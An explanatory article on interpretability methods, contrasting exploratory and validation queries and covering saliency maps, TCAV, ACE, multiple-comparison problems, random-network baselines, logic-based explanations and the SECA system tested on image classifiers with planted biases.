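# Exploratory and validation queries in interpreting a model

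## Two questions people ask about a trained model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains, in terms a person can understand, how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Most image classifiers and language models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can work out that behaviour just by reading the numbers, so people use explanation methods, procedures that turn a model's inputs, outputs or internal states into statements a person can follow. They use these methods to ask two kinds of question. In an exploratory query, they ask what a model has learned or relies on, without naming a candidate answer. In a validation query, also called a confirmatory query, they ask whether a stated expectation about the model is true.

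In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) illustrate the two questions with a classifier that tells photographs of ambulances from photographs of vans. An auditor might ask whether the classifier recognises ambulances by the red cross and flashing lights, or by something unrelated, such as the blue sky in the background. A developer with no particular suspicion would ask what the classifier relies on. Both have the same model and photographs, and they may even be worried about the same fault, but only the auditor starts with particular features in mind.

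The auditor and the developer also get different kinds of answers. In the paper's illustration, the auditor learns whether each item in the question is relevant to the label "ambulance". The cross sign together with the flashing light is relevant, and so is the blue sky. The developer gets a list of four entries, each paired with a label. One entry is also the cross sign with the flashing light, and another is a grey road with a black chassis, which is paired with "van". The grey road is background, just as the sky is, but asking about the sky would not have revealed it. The blue sky is not among the developer's four entries, so neither answer contains the other.

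For a validation query, the user supplies a model, a behaviour (here, the label "ambulance") and at least one candidate. The result is either a yes or no for each candidate or a number for how strongly it is associated with the behaviour. For an exploratory query, the user supplies the model and the behaviour, usually with a collection of inputs, but no candidate. The result is a set of candidates, often ranked. A candidate can be a single feature, a combination of features, or an absence, as in "orange stripe and light but no chassis". It can also be coarse, like the overall shape of the vehicle, or fine, like the sign on its side.

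### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns the model's general behaviour. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives the example of a model that makes predictions from a table of data. A local explanation lists how much each data point contributed to one prediction, and a global explanation gives the weight of each variable in the model. Almost all the studies in the survey included local explanations, because users need them when deciding whether to accept a particular recommendation. Subject-matter experts relied more on global ones. Exploratory and validation queries can each be local or global. The ambulance questions are global because they concern a whole class of photographs, but an auditor could also ask whether the sky changed the model's decision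 on one photograph.

Some developers build a model to be understandable from the start, for instance by adding a training constraint that forces it to use few features. Balayn and colleagues note that converting an existing model in this way can take a lot of resources and can lower its performance. Post-hoc explanation methods explain a finished model without changing it. An auditor who receives someone else's classifier will usually have to use these methods.

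The best-known post-hoc method for images is the saliency map, an image that marks the pixels to which a model's prediction is most sensitive. One common procedure computes the derivative ∂S_c/∂x_i for every pixel, where S_c(x) is the score the network gives to class c (such as "ambulance") on image x, and x_i is the value of pixel i. This derivative is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes, and pixels with a large derivative appear bright on the map. Other procedures pass the network's internal activity backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Both approaches tend to produce noisy maps that highlight some irrelevant pixels, and researchers have developed refinements to reduce the noise.

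A saliency map is a local explanation that partly answers an exploratory query. It does not require the user to name a candidate, but the user has to interpret the result. A bright patch over the cross on an ambulance door shows only a location. The classifier may be responding to the cross, the colour red or the edge of the door panel, and the user has to decide which. To learn what the classifier responds to in ambulances generally, the user has to repeat this for many images and reconcile the descriptions.

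A concept is a property that a person can name and that may be present in an input, such as "red cross". Concepts range from colours and contrasts through shapes and textures to whole objects, and people build larger concepts from smaller ones. Balayn and colleagues give the example of an ambulance, a car-shaped object with a red cross or a blue star on it. In their system, SECA, people name the bright areas of saliency maps so that exploratory and validation queries can be about concepts rather than pixels.

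### Origins in statistics

Statisticians drew a similar distinction in data analysis long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Rememberances of Things EDA* (Friendly, 2022) dates exploratory data analysis to "The Future of Data Analysis", a 1962 paper by the statistician John Tukey. Formal inference dominated the field at the time. A researcher chose a model and a hypothesis, then calculated whether the data were compatible with them. Tukey thought this left out much of what analysts do. He preferred an approximate answer to the right question, "which is often vague", to an exact answer to the wrong one. His 1977 textbook, *Exploratory Data Analysis*, calls this work "detective work" and relies heavily on simple graphs, which can lead analysts to questions they had not thought to ask.

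Exploration contrasts with hypothesis testing. *Exploratory and Confirmatory Data Analysis*, part of the documentation for the SAS statistics package, describes the exploratory phase as isolating patterns in the data, including deviations from a model that the analyst has already fitted. In the confirmatory phase, the analyst measures how far chance alone could account for such deviations. Tukey wanted data analysis to be "willing to err moderately often", so that incomplete evidence would more often suggest the right answer. That policy is sensible for collecting leads but poor for deciding whether a lead is true.

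Tukey did not want exploration to replace testing, though some readers thought his 1977 book gave that impression. The statistician Peter Huber, whom Friendly quotes, considered the 1962 paper crucial but said the book put too much emphasis on exploration and neglected its interplay with modelling.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

Measuring accuracy on a validation set is easy to mistake for a validation query. A validation set is a portion of the data that developers keep out of training to count how often the model is right, and that count doesn't show why the model gave its answers. Balayn and colleagues used photographs of three water animals in which almost every shark is in the ocean, the tench (a freshwater fish) appear with a fisherman beside grass or forest, and the lobsters lie on plates. A classifier that used only the background could score well on a validation set drawn from the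 same photographs. A validation query about the water, the grass or the plates would test whether the classifier relies on them.

The other activity is checking whether an explanation method is faithful, meaning that its output correctly describes the model. Unlike a validation query, which is about the model, this check is about the method. *Dead salmon* is a nickname for one way such a method can fail. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the day found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run a very large number of statistical comparisons without correcting for how many they ran.

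*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. For example, saliency maps can still look plausible after a model's trained weights are replaced with random ones. The paper also tests a randomly initialised, untrained version of the language model BERT, searching its internal states for traces of positive or negative sentiment as it processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Some simple correlations were nominally significant, and a probe (a small classifier trained on those internal states) predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. The paper calls this the easy case because a correction for multiple comparisons removes the apparent effect. The more worrying cases, according to the paper, are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

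An unfaithful explanation method can give a wrong answer to either kind of query, and a surprising answer does not by itself show whether the method or the model is at fault. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) discuss a model that detects tumours in X-ray images. Evaluators often compare the explanation with a medical expert's outline of the tumour and count a mismatch against the explanation method. But the method may be working properly and the model may be relying on the wrong part of the image, which is what an auditor would want to know. Telling these cases apart requires some independent knowledge of what the model does.

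### Other uses of the words

The vocabulary is not settled. Biecek and Samek divide research on explanation into two cultures and put exploration and checking in the same one, which they call RED, for research, explore and debug. It serves developers and researchers, who use explanations mostly during training, can cope with complicated ones, and need them to be faithful and actionable. The other culture is BLUE, named with letters from responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics. It serves people affected by a decision, such as bank customers or patients, who need simple explanations. Biecek and Samek describe RED as "model/validation-oriented", so in their terms a developer who asks what a model has learned, with no hypothesis, is doing validation-oriented work.

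Either audience can therefore make either kind of query. For example, a customer who asks a bank whether it refused him a loan because of his address is making a validation query, although he belongs to the BLUE audience.

Biecek and Samek draw the division to argue that researchers have neglected the RED side. They think people should use explanations to question models, extracting knowledge from those that perform well and finding and fixing bugs in those that do not. They looked at highly cited surveys of the field from the previous year and found that most were about trust, fairness and users' rights. This is suggestive, but it is an informal reading of a small sample. They want more exploration because investigators sometimes do not know what kind of signal or relationship there is to find, so no fixed set of explanations will be enough. The problem is worse for general-purpose models,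 because people put them to uses that nobody considered during training, and developers cannot write down expectations about those uses in advance.

In the best-known objection to this programme, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to the BLUE use of explanations, where an explanation can make a bad model look respectable to a layperson, whereas debugging is meant to expose a model's faults. Their reply addresses false reassurance to customers but is weaker on faithfulness, since a misleading explanation can lead a developer to look for the wrong bug.

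Other authors divide the field differently again. Biecek and Burzykowski (2021), in *Explanatory Model Analysis*, use "exploration" for extracting the relationships that a model has learned, and "examination" for finding its weaknesses and evaluating its performance, including its accuracy. In work on language models, *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction as the ambulance example, but uses the terms "concept discovery" and "concept detection". One of its open-ended questions is "What are the main concepts in this activation?", where an activation is a set of numbers inside the network as it processes a text. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "hypothesis validation" for testing whether reading a hypothesis proposed by software helps a language model tell apart samples from different stages of another model's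 training. This is still a validation query because the hypothesis exists before the test, even though no person had to think of it.

### Questions in between

Few real questions are purely of one kind. The statistician Andrew Gelman goes further and denies that there are two kinds. In *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), he points out that exploration is supposed to reveal the unexpected, and that a result can be unexpected only if the analyst expected something else. On his view, exploration checks a model of the data, as testing does, but the check is visual and the analyst often leaves the expectation unstated. A reader of his blog objected that a plot may suggest a straight line or a wave to someone who had assumed only that two quantities were related.

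Both points also apply to classifiers. The developer who finds grey road on the list is surprised because she expected the model to use the vehicle. But she had not named the road, so a method that could only test named candidates would not have helped her. Gelman advises making the expectation as explicit as possible before exploring, which is useful even to someone who keeps the two queries separate.

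A user may have a suspicion that is not yet a definite hypothesis. Someone who has looked through the shark, tench and lobster photographs may suspect "something about the background" without having thought of water, grass or plates. This narrows the search, but there is still no concept to test. Definite hypotheses also vary in how specific they are. Balayn and colleagues imagine a user who asks whether a cross indicates an ambulance, then whether an orange cross is a stronger sign, and finally whether the model has only learned the colour orange. Each question is a validation query, but the user is also still looking for the right description.

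Ziadeh and Knoche found the same mixture when they applied the statistical terms to user studies of explainable AI. They classified most of the tasks as exploratory, a smaller number as confirmatory and a few as both. They write that most analysts start with a hypothesis and form new ones from what they find, while others browse until something prompts a closer look.

Gelman (2022), in *exploratory and confirmatory data analysis*, reports that Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin distinguish planned tests of hypotheses formed beforehand from unplanned tests of hypotheses formed afterwards. They call the second kind exploratory, even though they are tests. The developer who notices grey road on her list and then asks whether the classifier relies on it is proposing a test of the second kind. Her question has the form of a validation query, but if she tests it on the same photographs that suggested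 it, the answer is likely to be yes whether or not the classifier relies on the road.

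## What each kind of question requires of a method

For a validation query, such as an auditor testing the suspicion that a classifier relies on blue sky, an explanation method needs a way to express the hypothesis and a test statistic, a number that should be high if the hypothesis is true. It also needs a baseline, which shows how high the number would be if the classifier ignored the sky, and enough data to tell the difference. For an exploratory query, such as a developer asking what the classifier relies on without suspecting anything in particular, the method needs a set of candidate answers and a way to rank them. Someone then has to name the top-ranked candidates, and the user needs some idea of what the set leaves out.

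Two methods for interpreting image classifiers, TCAV and ACE, have steps that correspond to most of these requirements. TCAV answers validation queries, and ACE uses TCAV to answer exploratory ones.

### Testing a named concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. In one example, the hypothesis is that a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The user expresses this hypothesis by collecting one set of images that show stripes and another of random images. Neither set has to come from the classifier's training data.

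The user then picks a layer of the network and records its activations for every image in both sets. If the layer has 1,000 units, each image becomes a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A linear classifier, trained to tell the striped images from the random ones, finds a flat boundary between the two groups of points. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped images. Moving a point along v should make the network's internal state more like the one a striped image produces.

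The next step is to find out whether such a move raises the score for "zebra". Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a zebra score. The sensitivity of image x to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

which is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move along v. A saliency map uses a similar derivative, but for one pixel at a time. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If it is 0.9, a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for nine photographs out of ten. Because the score counts only the sign of S(x), it shows how consistently a concept pushes the prediction up, but not how far.

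TCAV also needs a baseline, because any two sets of images produce a direction, even if both are random. Zebra photographs resemble one another, so their sensitivities to a meaningless direction may nearly all have the same sign. One meaningless direction might score 0.9 and the next 0.1. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the linear classifier, typically 500 times, against different random images. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard concepts that fail the test. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) describes a further comparison with directions trained on two sets of random images, which shows what scores meaningless directions get.

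At one layer of GoogleNet, a widely used image classifier, dots received a high score for zebras. The test eliminated that result, and stripes were consistently the most important of the concepts that passed.

The 500 runs vary the random images but use the same striped images and zebra photographs, so they are not 500 independent pieces of evidence about zebras. With enough runs, even a small departure from 0.5 becomes statistically significant, but more runs cannot show whether another collection of striped images would give the same answer.

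The example images also have to match the hypothesis being tested. Kim and colleagues checked this by sorting other photographs by how well they matched a concept's direction. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to "CEO", pinstripes came first, perhaps because the CEOs in the example images wore suits. Someone who used those images to test whether a classifier relies on a person being a CEO might be testing for suits instead. Balayn and colleagues add that users need 50 to 150 images per concept, and that images for combinations of concepts are even harder to collect, since the auditor might have to find ambulances with a cross but no sky behind them. However, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images per concept to find that arms were important to the label "dumbbell".

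A user with a narrower question can replace the random images with examples of rival concepts. For example, training the linear classifier to separate stripes from dots and mesh gives a direction for testing whether stripes matter more than those other textures.

To compare TCAV with a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, since a network that could still recognise cabs must have been using the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this approximate ground truth. The researchers also showed 50 online workers saliency maps from two of the networks, which gave them places to look but no statistic or baseline, and asked how important the picture and the caption were. The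 workers correctly judged which mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

A validation query can have a surprising answer. Kim and colleagues examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a relatively high TCAV score for grade 1, and the model did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor advising the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1. But the researchers could find this problem with TCAV only because someone had included the aneurysms among the concepts to test.

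### Searching for concepts

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object to this dependence on the user's list because the number of possible concepts is unlimited and people may fail to choose the right ones. Their method, ACE, takes candidate concepts from the photographs instead.

ACE starts with 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and cuts each into segments by grouping neighbouring pixels that look alike. It does this three times per photograph, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. Large segments may contain a wheel or a window, and small ones a patch of colour or texture. This gives up to 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 for the class.

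ACE then enlarges each segment to the size of a normal input, runs it through the classifier, and records the activations at one layer. It groups segments with similar activations into 25 clusters, keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, and discards clusters that are very small or come from only a few photographs. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept.

Finally, ACE computes a TCAV score for every cluster and ranks the clusters by score. The segments in a cluster replace the example images that a TCAV user would otherwise collect by hand. ACE is therefore a search that runs a validation test on each candidate. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which describes an interactive tool built on both methods, uses TCAV to filter out meaningless clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues note that another importance score could replace TCAV. ACE is exploratory because it supplies the candidates.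 Each candidate needs its own concept direction, so computing time grows with the number of candidates. *FastCAV* (2025) offers a faster way to compute these directions that gives similar explanations in both TCAV and ACE.

The search can find concepts a user might not have thought to test. When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. They inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important and the asphalt was not, as most people would hope.

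ACE does not name its clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe each cluster in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Participants were much better at judging whether segments belonged together, and picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time. So a cluster can be coherent even when people disagree about what to call it. This matters for a follow-up validation query, because relying on faces and relying on people are different hypotheses.

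ACE can find only concepts that are groups of pixels, so it cannot propose an absence, such as "no chassis". It also discards rare concepts by design, such as a cluster that may form from the grass segments of the only police van standing on grass. This is sensible for describing a whole class, but it would hide a fault that affects only a few photographs. The list can also contain duplicates. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network treats them differently or the clustering had split one concept into three.

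One way to estimate how much the list is missing is to test the classifier on the listed concepts alone. Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new images and kept only the segments that matched the top five concepts for each class. The classifier kept roughly 80% of its original accuracy. When they removed those concepts instead, it got more than 80% of its previously correct answers wrong. On average, then, the top five concepts contained much of what the classifier needed, but an average over 100 classes could hide a poor list for any one of them.

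### Many candidates and reused data

Testing more concepts also produces more false alarms. A test's significance level, a, is the probability of a false alarm, which here means concluding that the model relies on a concept when it does not. If a user tests m concepts and the model relies on none of them, the expected number of false alarms is m × a. In that case, at the usual level of 0.05, an auditor who tests only the blue sky has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A developer who tests 25 clusters should expect 1.25 false alarms, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. If she tests 25 clusters for each of 100 classes, she should expect 125 false alarms.

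Searching for combinations of concepts makes m grow quickly. Twenty concepts can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is a concern for SECA and any other system that searches this way.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 25 candidates, each one needs a p-value of at most 0.05/25 = 0.002. Kim and colleagues apply this correction for two tests (m = 2). But for golf balls alone, they plotted scores for three textures at ten layers of GoogleNet, or 30 combinations, so their correction covers only a fraction of the comparisons a reader can make.

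A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, where the method fails to report something the model relies on. Suppose the classifier relies on one of the 25 concepts, and a single test at a threshold of 0.05 would detect this 80% of the time. For a standard test of an average in a large sample, the probability of detection falls to about 39% at 0.002. Restoring it to 80% takes about twice as much data. The amount of data needed grows slowly as more candidates are added, and even 2,500 candidates need only about 3.3 times as much as one.

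The correction works only if the user knows m. ACE produces a countable list, but a person browsing photographs does not. The developer who noticed the grey road could also have noticed trees, shadows or the camera angle, and nobody knows how many such patterns would have caught her attention. Even if she then runs only one formal test, a test on the same photographs is likely to confirm the road pattern because it already stood out in them.

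A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect. Suppose a developer examines 25 independent candidates, none of which has any effect, and picks the one with the smallest p-value. That p-value will average 1/26, or about 0.04, so the candidate will usually look significant. Testing it again on the same data will give the same p-value, but on new data it has only a 5% chance of looking significant.

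She therefore needs held-out data, meaning data she did not use to form the hypothesis. The usual way to get it is to split the photographs before looking at them, then explore one part and test on the other. But a test that would detect a real effect 80% of the time with all the photographs will detect it only about 51% of the time with half of them. Exploration is also more likely to miss rare features. If a feature appears in 2% of photographs, a random set of 50 has a 36% chance of not containing it, and a random set of 25 has a 60% chance.

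Even so, splitting the data can be better than correcting for multiple comparisons. In the example with 25 candidates, splitting gives 51% power, compared with 39% for the Bonferroni correction on the full data, provided that exploring the first half ranks the right candidate first. Splitting also works when m, the number of candidates tested, is unknown.

People who study models can often get new data more easily than medical researchers, who may have to wait years for more patients. They can run the model again on new photographs or on inputs they construct. The ACE paper, for example, found its concepts in ImageNet's training images and checked their importance on images from the validation set.

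Held-out data protects against coincidence but not against a pattern common to the whole collection. If nearly every basketball photograph shows a jersey, the held-out ones will too. A test of association will then confirm that jerseys and the basketball label go together, even if the classifier is responding to something else that always accompanies the jersey.

### Explanations of systems with nothing to explain

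A large sample and a corrected threshold are also of little use if the baseline is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks, including saliency maps, probes, and searches for features or for circuits (small parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task).

The paper proposes using such networks as the baseline. The researcher first chooses a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. She then randomises the network's weights B times and repeats the entire analysis on each version. The p-value is

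p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is low enough for one test at 0.05. A search over 25 candidates needs at least 499 networks, because a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.002.

Comparing a model with randomised versions of itself can change the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes trained to detect positive or negative sentiment in every layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomised versions of BERT. The later layers were further ahead of the randomised versions than the early layers were, which is a reason not to conclude that BERT has learned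 nothing about sentiment.

Probes for parts of speech were more accurate on the trained network than on the randomised networks only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each input word, and it survives a pass through random layers. Comparing the probes' accuracy with guessing therefore overstates what the network learned.

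Some findings still hold under the stricter comparison. The researchers also tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of a small language model, Pythia-160m. For comparison, they kept its input representations and randomised everything after them. The input representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the randomised layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model predicted location clearly better than their randomised counterparts, so training those layers had improved the predictions.

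TCAV's usual baseline, random directions in the trained network, can show that stripes affect the zebra score more consistently than an arbitrary direction does, but not that the network learned this in training. Striped images differ from random ones in their pixels, and an untrained network may preserve enough of that difference for a linear classifier to find a stable direction. If the zebra score happens to rise along that direction, TCAV will show a consistent effect. An auditor can check for this by running the same test on randomised copies of the network.

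Several explanations can fit the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A system has an input that is 0 or 1 and two internal parts, A and B, which both copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off either part alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit will return A or B arbitrarily. Observing more inputs and outputs will not settle which is right, but a different experiment will. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which an explanation containing only B does not predict. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation containing only A, so only the explanation with both parts remains.

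For this reason, the paper recommends that researchers report a set of explanations that fit, or a probability distribution over explanations, instead of a single one. It also recommends reporting how badly even the best explanation fits, and how much the result changes with the random seed, the dataset and the choices made in the analysis. For a validation query, this means giving a range around a score such as TCAV's, and for an exploratory query, showing how much the list of results changes when someone repeats the search.

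The paper exempts exploratory work from its framework because exploration is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. This exemption is reasonable for a developer looking for ideas. It is harder to apply to ACE, because ACE's ranked list already includes test results and readers will naturally take the top entries as findings about the classifier.

### An exact version of the two queries

Researchers in logic-based explanation avoid sampling error altogether. They describe the classifier in logic and reason about every possible input. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, surveys this work. Its basic object is the abductive explanation, a set of features that is enough to force a prediction. If input v gets prediction c, then a set E is sufficient when

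for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then x also gets prediction c.

E is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and stops being sufficient when any feature is taken away.

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with four features, each 0 or 1, that predicts 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) has three explanations, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, none of which includes feature 4.

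An exploratory query finds one explanation or lists them all. A validation query checks whether a particular feature is relevant, meaning it occurs in at least one explanation, or necessary, meaning it occurs in all of them. In the example, features 1, 2 and 3 are relevant but none is necessary. In the system with two copies of its input, A and B are also relevant but not necessary, since each is part of some minimal explanation but neither is part of every one.

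When a bank refuses a customer a loan, his address is necessary to the decision if changing it alone could have changed the outcome. His address is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that was enough for a refusal, even if other facts would have been enough without it. The bank could therefore truthfully tell him that a different address would not have helped, even though his address was relevant.

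To find one explanation, an algorithm starts with all the features fixed and releases them one at a time. If releasing a feature allows the prediction to change, the algorithm fixes it again. With n features, this takes n checks. To decide whether a feature is necessary, the algorithm releases only that feature and makes one check. Deciding whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it appears in at least one explanation, is harder. The procedure for finding an explanation may end with one that omits the feature, and the algorithm then has to consider other explanations, of which there can be a great many. If a classifier takes a majority vote of 21 features and all of them are 1, any 11 of them form an explanation, so there are 352,716 explanations.

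Huang and colleagues work out the consequences for several kinds of classifier. In the table, polynomial time means the running time grows at a manageable rate as the classifier gets larger. NP-hard means no known algorithm is fast in every case. Σ₂ᵖ is a wider class of problems, in which the task is to decide whether some choice works against every possible reply. In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. A d-DNNF is a restricted kind of logical circuit.

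| Classifier | Find one explanation | Is this feature in every explanation? | Is this feature in some explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifier or d-DNNF | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Neural network | Feasible for a few tens of neurons | One check, but a costly one | In Σ₂ᵖ |

Checking a named candidate can be harder than searching without one. For monotonic classifiers, finding an explanation is easy, since a search can return whichever one it reaches first, but deciding whether a feature such as the address is relevant, meaning that at least one explanation contains it, is NP-hard. Deciding whether the feature is necessary, meaning that every explanation contains it, is easier than finding an explanation.

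Answering no can also take more work than answering yes. For monotonic classifiers, Huang and colleagues' algorithm proposes sets that contain the named feature and checks each one. In the voting example, it can confirm feature 1 on the second attempt, because the set {1, 2} forces the prediction but no longer does so when feature 1 is removed. For feature 4, it can answer no only after ruling out every set.

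The terms come from logical abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) requires the hypotheses to imply the observation without contradicting what is already known. According to *Abductive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Framework* (2024), relevance is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ and necessity among the hardest in the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ, both in classical logic and in the logic that the paper studies. Necessity is much harder to decide in abduction than for the features of an actual input, because an extra hypothesis can introduce a contradiction, while fixing another feature cannot. One check with all the other features fixed is therefore enough to decide whether a feature is necessary.

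Marques-Silva argues that people infer too much from results of this kind, because programs for solving logical problems can often handle very large cases of problems that are hard in theory. He reports explanations for random forests with thousands of nodes, a realistic size for practical use. For neural networks, the limit in 2022 was a few tens of neurons, far fewer than in an ordinary image classifier.

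Exact answers have other limits. "Every possible input" includes combinations of values that never occur, so a feature may count as relevant only because of inputs that nobody will ever submit. Marques-Silva describes ways to exclude such inputs, but someone has to specify which inputs those are. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, so the auditor cannot learn from an exact answer about one pixel whether the classifier relies on the sky.

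## A system built to answer both: SECA on image classifiers

SECA (Semantic Concept extraction and Analysis) works with concepts that people have named, not with pixels. Balayn and colleagues designed it to answer both exploratory and validation queries from the same data, including queries about several concepts at once. *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, a master's thesis by Soilis (2020), one of the designers, describes an earlier version of the system and includes many details that the later paper omits.

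### From pixels to a table

SECA needs a trained classifier and a random sample of images. In the first step, software computes a saliency map for each image. Balayn and colleagues use SmoothGrad, which makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their saliency maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)].

Here M is an ordinary saliency map, x is the image and each ε is a new sample of noise. A pixel that is bright in the map of only one noisy copy fades in the average. Ten copies with 5% noise were enough for these images.

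In the second step, people look at each image beside its map. They draw a box around every bright area, name the object in it with one word, and add attributes such as colour or length. For a bright patch on an ambulance, they might write "cross" and add the attribute "blue". Ignoring the dark areas saves work and excludes objects that the classifier seems not to use.

The third step merges different words for the same thing. Software corrects the spelling and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar meanings are close together. It then groups nearby vectors and gives each group a single name. This grouped "belly" with "stomach", but it also put the lobster's antenna among words for network equipment, because the vectors don't reflect context.

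The fourth step produces a table with one row per image and one column per concept. A cell contains 1 if an annotator named the concept in a bright area and 0 otherwise. For an orange cross, the columns for cross, orange and orange cross all contain 1. Another column holds the classifier's predicted label, even when it is wrong, so the analysis describes the classifier's decisions. A concept marked 0 may still be in the photograph, either because it is in a dark area or because an annotator overlooked it.

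The fifth step is statistical analysis. For each concept, software counts how often it occurs with each predicted label. It compares these observed counts, O, with the average counts, E, for a concept that has no connection to the label. The chi-square statistic adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Because χ² grows with the number of images, SECA converts it to Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For a concept that is either present or absent, V = √(χ²/N), where N is the number of images. For example, Soilis examined a classifier that labels pedestrians as male or female. Annotators had written "short" for 70% of the images it labelled male and 9% of those it labelled female, which gave a V of 0.61.

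### Two queries on one table

To make a validation query, the user writes an expression with AND, OR and NOT, such as "orange stripe AND light AND NOT chassis". SECA adds a column with a 1 in every row that satisfies the expression, then tests that column against the predicted labels. In the ambulance task, stripes are usually associated with ambulances, but stripes without a flashing light were associated with vans (V = 0.44).

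OR is useful when a fine vocabulary spreads the evidence over many columns. In a task with photographs of sharks, lobsters and tench, the separate parts of the shark each scored about 0.65 or lower. Joined with OR, they scored 0.83, above the background's 0.74. The separate columns would have misled an auditor who asked whether the classifier relied more on the shark than on its surroundings.

For an exploratory query, SECA runs the same test on every column, discards those with a p-value of 0.05 or more, and ranks the rest by V. It then forms absences and pairs from the concepts that passed, and tests those too.

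SECA also has two tools for finding longer combinations. The first searches for rules such as "neck AND hair → male" and ranks them by lift, which is the label's share of images with the combination divided by its share of all images. If a combination occurs only with one label, its lift is 1 divided by that label's share of all images, however rare the combination is. In the fish task, the top 20 rules all had a lift of 3.19. Soilis had to remove combinations found in fewer than 20% of images to get a useful list.

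The second tool is a decision tree, which sorts the images by yes-or-no questions about concepts. One path through the pedestrian tree led to 25 images without long hair, ears, background, black or road, and predicting "male" for all 25 was 96% accurate. But with 78 concepts and only 300 images, the tree fits chance patterns in the sample. Balayn and colleagues recommend using only its first few levels when data are scarce.

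### Tests with planted biases

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary classifier has learned, so Balayn and colleagues trained some classifiers to have known biases. They used three tasks: labelling pedestrians as male or female in 49,000 images, telling sharks, lobsters and tench apart in 4,500 photographs, and telling ambulances from moving vans in 3,000. They used two network architectures, Inception V3 and VGG16. They annotated 300 images per task themselves, although Soilis reports 200 for each of the pedestrian datasets with text.

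Those datasets had text stamped on the images, and the text differed between men and women in four ways.

| Images of women | Images of men | High-ranking concepts (Cramér's V) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Date and time | hour (0.93), NOT hour (0.93) |
| White date | Yellow date | yellow (0.94), white (0.83) |
| Half date; half date, time and city | Half date and time; half date and city | city AND NOT hour (0.46), city AND hour (0.45) |
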